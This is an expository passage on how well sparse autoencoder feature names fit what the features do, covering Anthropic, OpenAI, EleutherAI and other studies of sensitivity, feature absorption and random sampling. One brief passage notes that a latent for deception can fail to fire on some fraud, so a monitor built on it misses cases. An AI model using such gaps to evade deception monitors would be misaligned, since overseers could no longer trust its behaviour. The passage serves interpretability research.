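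Templeton and colleagues had partly answered this objection in advance, writing that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. The commenter on Huben's post who suggested weighting firings by strength made the same point, and argued that weak firings can have their own explanation. For example, a latent might add up two signals, one for the bridge and one for positive feeling. Its strong firings would need the bridge, while some weak ones would come from cheerful text about any subject. The bridge name would then fit the strong firings but be incomplete for the rest.

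The choice of weighting makes a very large difference. Imagine a latent that fires 10,000 times. The name fits 800 of the firings, each with a strength of 20, and doesn't fit the other 9,200, each with a strength of 2. The share of its activity that fits the name is

$$s_p = \frac{\sum_{\text{firings that fit}} f^{\,p}}{\sum_{\text{all firings}} f^{\,p}}$$

where $f$ is the strength of a firing and $p$ sets how much strength counts.

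| Weight given to each firing | Total that fits | Total that doesn't | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ($p=0$) | 800 | 9,200 | 8% |
| Strength ($p=1$) | 16,000 | 18,400 | 47% |
| Strength squared ($p=2$) | 320,000 | 36,800 | 90% |

Squaring the strength makes sense for reconstruction because the SAE's training loss measures squared error. Removing a firing of strength $f$ changes the reconstructed activation by a squared distance of $f^2$, if the latent's direction has length 1. So Huben could be right that the name fits under a tenth of the firings, even if the strong firings account for most of what the latent adds to the activation.

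Neither weighting directly measures the effect on what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues' remark about rounding small activations to zero concerns reconstruction error, and they give no figure for it. They also compared firing strength with effect on the answer for two prompts, and the results are a reason not to treat strength as a measure of effect. However, they compared different latents, while the commenter's argument is about strong and weak firings of the same latent.

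Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by setting only the bridge feature's weak firings to zero across a large sample of ordinary text, measuring how much worse the model's predictions became, and then doing the same with only the strong firings. If removing the weak firings made almost no difference, the name would describe nearly everything the feature does for the model. If it made predictions worse on text unrelated to the bridge, the name would leave out part of what the feature does. An alarm based on the feature would still need a count of false positives, because a weak firing can set off the alarm even if it doesn't affect the model's output.

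### Texts on which a feature should fire but doesn't

A name can also be wrong because the feature does not fire on some of the text that the name covers. Templeton and colleagues checked for this only with the Wikipedia sentences about the bridge, a test they call basic. They explain that measuring sensitivity rigorously requires a fair sample of text about a concept, which is hard to generate without bias. Many features may also represent something narrower than their example texts suggest, so they would not fire on passages chosen to match the name.

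As a simple alternative, Huben suggested searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how strongly the feature fires on it. This would take little work and would work for rare subjects, but it would miss passages that describe the bridge without naming it.

In July 2024, three Anthropic researchers, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson, looked for suitable text instead of writing it. For each of the four opening features, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rate how relevant the concept was to each snippet, from 0 to 10. They counted a feature as detecting its concept if it fired anywhere in a snippet, which is a lenient standard.

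Even with about 20 million tokens, they didn't find enough text about the Golden Gate Bridge to test its feature. The other three mostly stayed silent on snippets where their concept was present, including ones that Claude and human checkers rated highly relevant. The researchers print one missed snippet for each feature:

| Feature | Snippet on which it never fired | Claude's rating |
|---|---|---|
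| Brain sciences | A scientific passage on why nerve fibres don't grow back through a scar | 10 |
| Transit infrastructure | Online comments about ring-road traffic and tunnel-boring machines | 9 |
| Tourist attractions | A narrator's description of the temple of Angkor Wat | 9 |

The three features still ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 10% of their dictionaries for how many of the most relevant snippets they fired on, but many other features fired on more. The most responsive feature for brain science seems to fire on descriptions of experimental methods in studies of people, and the researchers couldn't interpret the most responsive one for transit. A feature for the history of tourist attractions did best, firing on every snippet rated 9 or higher.

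The researchers also found latents that fired where the showcased feature didn't, such as one that fires very close to the word "brain". They suggest that families of latents may cover a broad topic together, each responding to slightly different situations. But they could not account for all the clear cases this way, and they recommend more cautious language, since a feature may be "subtly related to a concept rather than fully representing that concept". The notes are preliminary, but they are the most direct evidence on these three showcased features, and they come from the company that showcased them.

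Anthropic researchers ran into a similar problem when they searched with pairs of prompts. In an August 2024 note, they describe how a "flower" feature might fire on a description of one kind of flower and not another. In the test they built from this, Claude writes two sentences that are as alike as possible, except that only one involves a certain concept, such as the taste of coffee or a person keeping a secret. The researchers find a latent that fires on only one of the sentences. Claude then sees the latent's example texts and has to say which sentence activated it. The researchers score the answers twice, once counting them equally and once weighting them by activation strength, as Huben's commenter had suggested.

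### Measuring sensitivity without a name

A latent can get a low sensitivity score because its name is too broad. "Brain sciences," for example, covers so much text that no single latent is likely to fire on all of it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by leaving names out of the test. For each latent, they collect 15 short texts that activate it, ten from its strongest firings and five sampled with a preference for stronger ones. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten new texts with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

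They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most latents they tested did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

The language model might have written poor imitations, so the researchers showed annotators 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate their latent, mixed with real examples and texts written for other latents, without saying which was which. The annotators judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% for actual examples. They rated only one of the 62 unrelated. So the failures were mostly due to the latents.

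The results also suggest that sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of about a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same trend in all seven SAE designs they tried. The original design with a penalty on activation strength, which Templeton and colleagues used, consistently had low sensitivity. Nobody has run this test on the Claude dictionaries, but the largest of them is about 32 times the size of the largest that Tian and colleagues tested.

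These averages are probably too high. To be included, a latent had to fire on at least 15 texts in a sample of 2 million tokens, and still fire on at least 90% of its own examples after the researchers shortened them. In the million-latent dictionary, 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled met both requirements. A latent for something as rare as one particular bridge could easily fail the first.

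An average above 0.85 is compatible with Anthropic's finding that three showcased features mostly miss their concepts, because the two tests measure different things. Tian and colleagues test whether a latent fires on close imitations of its own examples, while Anthropic's researchers tested whether it fires on anything its name covers. A latent can do well on the first test and badly on the second if its name is broader than its examples. Readers usually have only the name, so the Anthropic test is closer to how they will understand a showcased feature.

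### A latent that skips the word "short"

Some of the gaps have a known cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) chose the task of identifying a word's first letter, because the right answer is always clear. They trained a linear probe to read the first letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe for each letter.

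In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for an early layer of the model, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, is 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word and a probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other forms of the word, fires instead.

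Latent 1085 carries the missing information about the letter. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's S direction as latent 6510's is, but it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as 6510 fires on other words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off on "short" affected the model's choice of the letter S far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect almost vanished. They call this feature absorption, because the more specific latent has absorbed part of the general one's function.

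Training favors this arrangement because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{h}$ the direction for "short", both with length 1 and at right angles. The activation for the word "short" is $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h}$, because the word has both properties. An SAE with a separate latent for each property has to fire both at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "short" latent instead has the direction $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h}$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, firing it alone at strength 1 rebuilds the activation exactly, and the penalty is $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$.

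For this to work, the "starts with S" latent must stay silent on "short" and still fire on other S words. Encoder weights of $\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{h}$ do exactly that:

$$(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{h})\cdot\mathbf{s} = 1, \qquad (\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{h})\cdot(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{h}) = 1-1 = 0$$

The left-hand equation is for an ordinary S word and the right-hand one is for "short". The SAE loses no accuracy and incurs a smaller penalty, so training pushes it towards a latent that has an exception.

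Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial setting with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When they made one concept occur only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

They then found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those where fewer latents fire at once. They think their measure underestimates the problem, since it counts a case only if the main latents don't fire at all and a single other latent clearly takes over. The measure also doesn't work past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

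All these measurements are about spelling, so they don't show how often absorption affects latents for subjects like deception or bias. But the same cause applies to any general concept that always accompanies a more specific one. A latent for deception might not fire on a common kind of fraud that has its own latent, and someone reading its example texts couldn't notice, because a feature browser shows only texts on which the latent fires. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where this would matter, because a monitor needs to catch every instance.

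### The same neuron on different collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) warned about top-activating examples well before SAEs became popular. They ran four collections of sentences through BERT, a language model from Google, and listed the ten sentences that activated each neuron in its final layer most strongly.

The top sentences for neuron 221 looked like good evidence of a single meaning, until the researchers changed the collection:

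| Collection | Strongest sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | Sentences about events that begin with a date |
| Novels | Characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase |

To see how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences had activated some neuron most strongly or been picked at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. The samples were small (25 neurons and 29 random sets), but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

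Random directions in BERT's activation space did just as well as neurons, with a pattern in 82% of the sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mostly by the shape of that space. Similar sentences sit close together, so the ten furthest along any direction usually have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along the same direction differ between collections. A pattern can therefore be real in one collection without holding in the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues also allow for some annotator error, and recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

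An SAE latent's strongest examples should depend less on the choice of text than a BERT neuron's, because the latent is inactive on nearly all text while the neuron has some activation on every sentence. But the choice still matters. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the latents in a dictionary never fired. When they used a version of The Pile, which was closer to the SAEs' training text, only 1% never fired. A feature browser that used the web text would have had no examples for many latents that were working normally.

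### Labels from the top texts and from the whole range

If a feature fires strongly and weakly on different kinds of text, its label will depend on which texts the labeler saw. In a July 2024 comparison on latents for GPT-2 and Llama models, EleutherAI had a language model write some labels from the 10, 20 or 40 strongest examples and others from random samples of all the texts on which the latent fired.

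The researchers scored each label by how well another language model could use it to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. To choose the activating texts, they ranked the feature's activations by strength, split them into ten equal groups, and drew equally from each. Labels written from the strongest examples were narrower and scored worse than labels written from the whole range, which did better on weak activations.

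The comparison somewhat favours the broader labels, because the test texts also come from the whole range of firing strengths. EleutherAI's researchers acknowledge that drawing the labelling examples and the test texts from the same range should raise the scores. Whether the broader labels are better depends on how much the weak firings matter, which Huben and his commenter disagree about.

A wider selection of texts also has drawbacks. Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, found that labels from the top texts tend to be concise and accurate for those texts but miss much of the rest. Labels from a random sample cover more but sometimes fit the strongest examples less well. Labels from equal numbers of texts in each tenth of the firings can be too broad to be useful. For example, one latent fires on phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "circle back". Its label starts with "Prepositions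 and verbs denoting directional movement or change", where a person might have written "going back".

For some latents, neither selection will produce a good label. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model write words related to reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but the preceding texts have nothing simple in common, so a name based on them would miss the pattern.

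Vague labels also cause problems when people use them. EleutherAI asked a model to write sentences that should activate a latent, given only its label, and the sentences failed to do so for a significant fraction of 300 labels. In early experiments, Tian and colleagues added an automatic label to the example texts in their prompt, and the new texts became less likely to activate the latent. They suspect that the labels were sometimes too general or imprecise.

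More recent work tends to combine the strongest examples with examples from across the range of firing strength, and to test the labels more strictly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of firing strength. A second model then tests the label on separate articles. In some test passages, the latent is silent but another latent with a similar direction fires, so a label that describes only the general topic will do badly.

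## What random samples say about typical latents

Readers can't learn much about the millions of undisplayed latents from how well names fit a few displayed features. To find out what those latents are like, researchers have to pick latents at random, judge each one, and count the failures along with the successes. A few groups have done this or something close to it, but their figures are hard to compare directly because they used different judges, texts, and rules for excluding latents.

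### The arithmetic of a gallery

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live latents, and the body of their report lists about fifty latents. Even if all fifty came from this dictionary and each responds cleanly to its named concept, they show only that at least 50 of its latents, or about 0.0004%, are clean. The list is equally consistent with any share from 0.0004% to 100%, because a skilled searcher will find fifty clean latents whether they are common or rare.

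| Share of live latents that are clean | Clean latents to choose from | Galleries of 50 without a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% | 50 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 240 |
| 10% | 1.2 million | 24,000 |
| 70% | 8.4 million | 168,000 |

A longer gallery hardly helps. If Anthropic published 5,000 perfect examples, the lowest possible rate would rise only to 0.04%.

Now suppose that someone draws 100 latents at random and judges 70 of them clear. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

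$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share judged clear (0.7), $n$ is the number of latents drawn (100), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range runs from 60% to 78%. The size of the dictionary doesn't appear in the formula, so 100 random latents are about as informative about 12 million as about 12,000. The researcher has to judge more latents to narrow the range. With 280 clear out of 400, it would run from 65% to 74%.

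Random samples are likely to miss rare latents, though, so researchers who want to show that a particular kind of latent exists still have to search for it. If one latent in 1,000 concerned deception, a random sample of 100 would include one only about 10% of the time. The chance that a sample of that size would include the Golden Gate Bridge feature is one in 120,000.

### One rater, 412 intervals

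The blind rating in Anthropic's 2023 report used such a draw, which Bricken and colleagues mixed with neurons. Adam Jermyn formed an interpretation of each unit from its texts and promoted words. He could give 3 points for his confidence in it, 5 for how well the strongly highlighted tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the promoted words fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. That makes 14. (He could give one more point when the promoted words that didn't fit were clearly separate in strength from those that did, but a unit with full marks for its promoted words had none of these.)

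The median score was 12 for the latents' intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means Jermyn couldn't form a guess about what the neuron responds to. The researchers regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable, though they call this cut-off very subjective.

The rater didn't know which units were latents, so generosity can't explain the gap between the median scores of 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. At least half of the latent intervals he scored were well above the cut-off of 8, but the median doesn't show how many fell below it, which a reader who opens a latent at random would want to know. The sample of 162 units included neurons, so it contained fewer than 162 latents. Strong activations also counted for far more than their share, because the intervals were of equal width, as in a feature browser.

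The result also depends on which latents were eligible. Bricken and colleagues left out the 460 dead or very rare latents, so the rating covers 89% of the dictionary. They report anecdotally that almost none of the very rare latents are interpretable and almost all the others are. They think the very rare latents are a by-product of training and don't correspond to anything in the model.

In this dictionary the exclusion doesn't change much, but in another it would. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, trained his own SAE on a different one-layer model and described it in a comment published with the 2023 report. A significant fraction of its latents were interpretable, but more than half of all the latents belonged to a cluster that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all the latents in the cluster had almost the same encoder weights, and on one input 95% of them fired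 at once. Nanda couldn't work out what they had in common. If he had left them out, as Bricken and colleagues did with theirs, any share of interpretable latents he reported would have described less than half of his dictionary.

A cut-off for rarity also can't simply be carried from one dictionary to another. Nanda's cluster of rare latents starts at one firing per 10,000 tokens. In Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the average live latent fires less than once in 40,000 tokens. That would count as suspiciously rare by Nanda's cut-off, but the dictionary includes the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which is rare for a good reason.

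### One hundred latents from Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues saved strong claims, "such as most features being interpretable", for a later part of their report, which contains three checks on random latents.

In one analysis, the researchers checked whether latents were copies of neurons. They took a random subset of the latents in the 1M dictionary and calculated each one's correlation with every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. So most of these latents don't just duplicate individual neurons, which a researcher could have found without the SAE. The test doesn't measure whether the latents are easy to interpret.

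In another, they inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand. The neurons seemed significantly less interpretable than the latents and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. The researchers don't give scores, say how many people looked, or mention hiding which units were neurons.

In the largest check, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used each explanation to predict how the unit would fire on text it hadn't seen. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average by this measure. The researchers also scored random latents and neurons for specificity on the 0-to-3 rubric, and the latents again scored significantly higher.

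All these results compare latents with neurons. The median neuron in the 2023 ratings scored zero, so a latent could easily score higher and still be hard to interpret. The report promises evidence that most features are interpretable, but its text doesn't give the share of latents that meet any fixed standard. Its evidence shows only that latents are more interpretable than neurons. Templeton and colleagues also don't specify which of the three dictionaries supplied the 100 latents. If it was the 1M dictionary, as in the correlation check, the sample is weak evidence about the 34M dictionary, which has 12 times as many live latents.

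The researchers used the same rubric for the four opening features, so this is the closest that any of these studies comes to comparing showcased features with random ones. The strong activations of the four all fitted their names, but for random latents the text gives only a comparison with neurons. Even with fuller results, the two groups would not be on quite equal terms, because people had named the bridge feature carefully, whereas a model writes the description of each random latent. A random latent may therefore score poorly because its description is poor.

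### Automatic scores for hundreds of latents

Dictionaries with millions of latents need less labour-intensive ways to judge each latent. Gao and colleagues report "anecdotally" that many of their latents show recognisable patterns in random firings, but they give no rate in the main text.

Gao and colleagues used Neuron to Graph to build word patterns for each latent, then checked the patterns on another 16 of its firings. Patterns for TopK SAEs matched over 1.5 times as many of a latent's firings as patterns for the older design, which uses a penalty, but with slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that latents in the older design fire spuriously more often. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries use the older design.

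Their results show how a score can mislead. Some of the latents that were easiest to explain came from a dictionary of only 2,048 latents, with 512 active on each token, and many of these latents fired almost all the time. If a latent fires on 90% of tokens, a pattern that matches every token has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, but we learn nothing about the latent from it.

EleutherAI scored 350 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary of about 132,000. Language models wrote the explanations, and one of the researchers wrote explanations for 35 latents as a check on the models. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, then had to decide which texts activate the latent. For each latent it saw 50 texts that do, five from each tenth of the firings ranked by strength, and 20 that don't. A judge that answered yes every time would be right on 50 of the 70, so the researchers used a balanced score:

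$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firing texts recognised}}{50} + \frac{\text{silent texts rejected}}{20}\right)$$

Now the judge that always says yes gets 50%, the same as one that tosses a coin.

As in Anthropic's work, the weaker firings were harder to score. The researchers didn't trust the judge completely, so in a second version of the test they highlighted the wrong tokens in some texts and Llama had to identify those texts. They write that it "utterly fails" at this, although they had chosen the wrong tokens at random and the mistakes should have been easy to spot. They suspect the task was too hard for the model. The explanations may also have been loose enough to fit the wrong tokens.

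A judge would call a latent for one word very clear, but no report would put it in a gallery. EleutherAI looked for latents like this among 1,000 random ones from GPT-2. The researchers picked out the latents that respond to a few particular tokens, placed such a token among 19 random ones, and checked whether the latent still fired. In the early layers, a substantial portion of latents passed, meaning that they fire on the token whatever surrounds it.

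*Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper on Google DeepMind's dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, includes another large comparison, covering the TopK, gated and JumpReLU SAE designs. People and a language model rated latents from dictionaries of 131,000 latents each, taken at three depths of Gemma 2 9B. The three designs scored about the same on both sets of ratings. The choice among these newer designs therefore probably matters little for how clear the typical latent is, but the comparison leaves out the older design behind the bridge feature.

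### Finding the odd text out

Every automatic score so far depends on a written explanation, so a low score can mean that the latent is muddled or that its explanation is badly written. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids explanations by asking a judge to pick the intruder from five passages of 32 tokens each. Four of the passages activate the latent and come from the same tenth of its firings. The intruder activates other latents but not this one. A judge who guesses will be right 20% of the time.

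The researchers themselves judged 105 latents. These came from TopK dictionaries of 32,000 latents, trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model. The passages came from the SAEs' training text. To keep judges from learning a latent as they went along, the researchers shuffled the latents and hid which tenth the passages came from.

They picked the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for passages from the strongest tenths. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%, which is close to guessing.

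Accuracy in this test overstates how often the judge saw the pattern, because guesses sometimes come out right. Suppose that a judge either sees the pattern and is always correct, or sees nothing and guesses. If $a$ is the accuracy and $k$ is the share of trials in which the judge saw the pattern, then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{5}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a-0.2}{0.8}$$

With $a = 0.64$, $k$ is 0.55. On this reading, the researchers recognised what the four passages had in common slightly more than half the time.

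Most latents seem to lie somewhere between clear and meaningless, with a pattern that people can see in some sets of passages and not in others. An average score of 64% could also come from a dictionary where 55% of latents are perfectly clear and the rest are noise, but then close to 45% of the latents would score near 20%. Only one in seven scored below 30%.

The paper doesn't spell out whether the 105 latents were a random draw. If they were, the third that scored above 80% is consistent with a true share between about 25% and 43%, and the one in seven with a share between 9% and 22%. Each latent's score is also noisy, because the researchers saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most of them. A latent on which they would be right 70% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of scoring above 80% on 15 sets, so the top third probably includes some latents that scored that high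 by chance.

The test can be too easy. Someone who wrongly thinks that a latent responds to every "stop" can still tell four passages that end in "don't stop" or "can't stop" from a random one. A high score shows that the passages have something in common, but the judge may be wrong about what it is. The test can also be too hard, because a latent whose role is to influence the model's next words may fire on texts with nothing visible in common.

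Paulo and Belrose then gave the same test to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores for the same latents. People mostly found the latents clearer than Claude did, so Claude's scores generally didn't overstate how clear the latents were to people. The weaker Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, barely better than chance, and a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that nearly the whole dictionary was noise. EleutherAI's recognition score, for which a model reads an explanation and picks out the activating texts, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human results, compared with 0.77 for the version with highlighted tokens.

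The researchers then used larger samples, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. On 1,800 latents, accuracy fell for weaker activations but stayed well above chance. On 3,700 latents, they changed the test so that all five passages activated the latent and the intruder differed only in how strongly. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama found the intruder 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents don't simply switch on for one concept, since strong and weak passages would then look alike.

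| Study | Latents judged | Judge | Texts | Dead or very rare latents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Part of a sample of 162 units | One author, blind | Whole range of strengths, in equal-width intervals | Left out | Median 12 out of 14; neurons 0 |
| Templeton and colleagues, by hand | 50 | The researchers | Not stated | Not stated | Clearer than 50 neurons |
| Templeton and colleagues, automatic | 100 | Claude 3 Opus | Unseen text | Not stated | Clearer than 100 neurons on average |
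| EleutherAI | 350 | Llama 3 70B | Five from each tenth of firings, plus 20 silent texts | Not stated | Scores fall for weak firings |
| Paulo and Belrose | 105 | The researchers | Four from one tenth of firings, plus an intruder | Not stated | 64% correct; chance is 20% |

Even when a study doesn't state a rule for which latents to test, its test excludes dead latents, because a latent that never fires has no passages to show anybody and so can't lower the score. This hardly matters for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, where 7% of latents are dead. In Anthropic's 34M dictionary, about 65% are dead, so even if 70% of the live latents were clear, they would make up only about a quarter of all latents.

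Nobody outside Anthropic can run the intruder test on the dictionaries behind the bridge, code error and deception features. The bridge feature would almost certainly do well on passages from the strongest tenth of its activations. If Robert Huben read Anthropic's chart correctly, it might do rather badly on passages that activate it less strongly.

### The charge of cherry-picking

On the day Anthropic published its report on Claude 3 Sonnet, Stephen Casper (2024) responded in *EIS XIII*, a post in a series on interpretability for engineers. He praised the report's "brilliant experiments" but wrote that it relied on "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". A streetlight demo works because the researchers chose a task where they already knew their method worked well.

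Casper had published ten predictions about the report two weeks earlier, each with a probability $p$. He gave the report $1-p$ points for each prediction that came true and subtracted $p$ for each one that didn't, so the total is the number that came true minus the number he expected. By his count three came true and the total was −0.74, which means he had expected about 3.7. He was more worried that Anthropic kept showing what SAEs could do in selected cases and hadn't shown that they beat other methods on a practical task.

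He also accused the report of making claims that are defensible if read modestly but easily taken to mean something bolder. His examples include the sentence "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models." A few dozen good latents are enough to make that true, but many readers will take it to mean that the features are interpretable in general, and the gallery is no evidence for that. Casper is right, and the report's random comparisons don't fully answer him, because they show only that latents are clearer than neurons.

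But his post doesn't mention those comparisons, which have some value as evidence. Anthropic drew 100 latents at random and published the result. He was also right that the report left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, such as the 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT. Gao and colleagues cited that paper a month later, when they warned about overly broad explanations.

Some commenters on the post defended the showy examples. One thought they were important for building excitement about the field, and that it mattered a lot whether the method would work on a large model at all. Another asked whether steering didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that a fair experiment would involve choosing a list of changes in advance, testing whether SAEs could make them, and comparing the results with other methods.

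### What a striking example can prove

Olah and Jermyn, two of the Anthropic researchers, argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* for giving striking examples more weight. They compare interpretability with the early days of other sciences. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells needed no error bars, they say, because a pattern that detailed could not have come from the microscope or from chance. They call this the "signal of structure". It holds up even when the examples are cherry-picked, because the cells would still be real if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull things and not reported them.

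Olah and Jermyn think researchers who count too early may carefully measure something that doesn't matter. They don't object to counting itself, and Jermyn scored 412 intervals blind. They give an example from Anthropic's own work, a change to SAE training that looked very promising in the summary statistics until somebody read the features and saw that the statistics were misleading. OpenAI's latents that fire nearly all the time, and are therefore "easy to explain", can mislead researchers in the same way.

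The argument works well for claims that something exists. For example, Anthropic's code error feature fired on some texts and not others in a pattern that is hard to explain as an accident.

Interpreting a latent found by search needs more care when the search is very large. Hooke might have examined hundreds of objects, but an SAE search goes through millions of latents. If a meaningless latent had one chance in 100,000 of passing some test by luck, a dictionary of 12 million live latents could contain about 120 that pass. A pattern has to be much less likely than that to occur by chance before we can rule out luck. The best protection is to find the latent with one text and then test it on others, which is more or less what Templeton and colleagues describe for the code error feature. The search didn't use the later tests to pick the latent, so selection can't explain why it passed them.

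Olah and Jermyn add that the structure must not come from another source. They give the example of saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on. Some of these look detailed only because the original image was. The same could happen with text. Ten passages about bridges have a lot in common whatever the model does with them, which is why researchers have also trained SAEs on networks with random weights.

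The argument doesn't help us understand the typical latent. Hooke's drawing shows that cells exist, but not what share of the objects he studied were made of them. Olah and Jermyn seem to accept this, writing in a note on further reading, "Once you recognize cells, you can count them." They also warn that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work, which is the danger Casper had in mind.

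### Starting from a list of London boroughs

To make a gallery, researchers start from latents and then find names for them. Casper suggested the reverse, starting from a list fixed in advance and then looking for latents. Templeton and colleagues had done something similar with the boroughs of London, finding latents for about 60% of them in the 34M dictionary. They found none for around 13 of the 32 boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name dozens of streets in many London boroughs.

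The borough search is the only result in this section about the Claude dictionaries that gives failures as a share of attempts. It measures the share of concepts that have a latent, whereas a random sample measures the share of latents that are clear. A dictionary could do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. For example, if all 12 million latents responded to "the" in different kinds of sentence, a judge might find every one of them clear, but none would represent a borough.

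The researchers looked only at the top five latents for each phrase, which lowers the 60% figure because a borough latent in sixth place would count as missing. A generous standard for judging Claude's descriptions raises it. The person judging them accepted a description if it specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. In the researchers' example, "mid-20th century physicists" would fail as a description for Richard Feynman, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely pass. There's no way to tell from the report which effect is larger.

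Boroughs are also not a random sample of concepts, since their names appear quite often in English text. A concept mentioned much more rarely would be less likely to have its own latent. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is more than 80 times as many as their largest dictionary has.

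An SAE can retain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it in combination. In the researchers' example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together be enough to pick out New York City. A borough without its own latent might be represented in the same way, even though a search of the dictionary for its name would find nothing.

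## Tests on random networks and repeated training runs

A latent's good examples can reflect the text more than the model. To check for this, researchers have trained SAEs on networks with random weights and examined what the latents respond to. They have also retrained the same SAE from a different random seed to see whether a latent that looks good in one run also appears in another.

### Shuffled weights in the 2023 report

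Bricken and colleagues took their one-layer model, randomly shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, and trained a new SAE on the result. Shuffling keeps the same mix of large and small weights but destroys what the model had learned.

Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as code. The researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for any latent that responded to more than one token. They concluded that training creates richer structure in a model's activations than the text alone would. They published the latents so readers could check, but they reached this conclusion by reading through the latents, without the blind scoring they used for the trained model.

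Towards Monosemanticity also gives an argument that doesn't depend on a random network. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the model does with them. If the latent that fires on Arabic script also makes Arabic characters more likely to come next, that match can't be an accident of how the SAE grouped the text. This is a good reason to give more weight to showcased features whose effects on the output fit their names.

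### Random versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released the untrained weights. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Random, including embeddings | They replaced all weights with random numbers that have the same mean and variance |
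| Random, except embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent each token |
| Step 0 | They used the developers' original weights from before training |
| Control | They kept the trained model but fed it fresh random noise in place of each token's vector |

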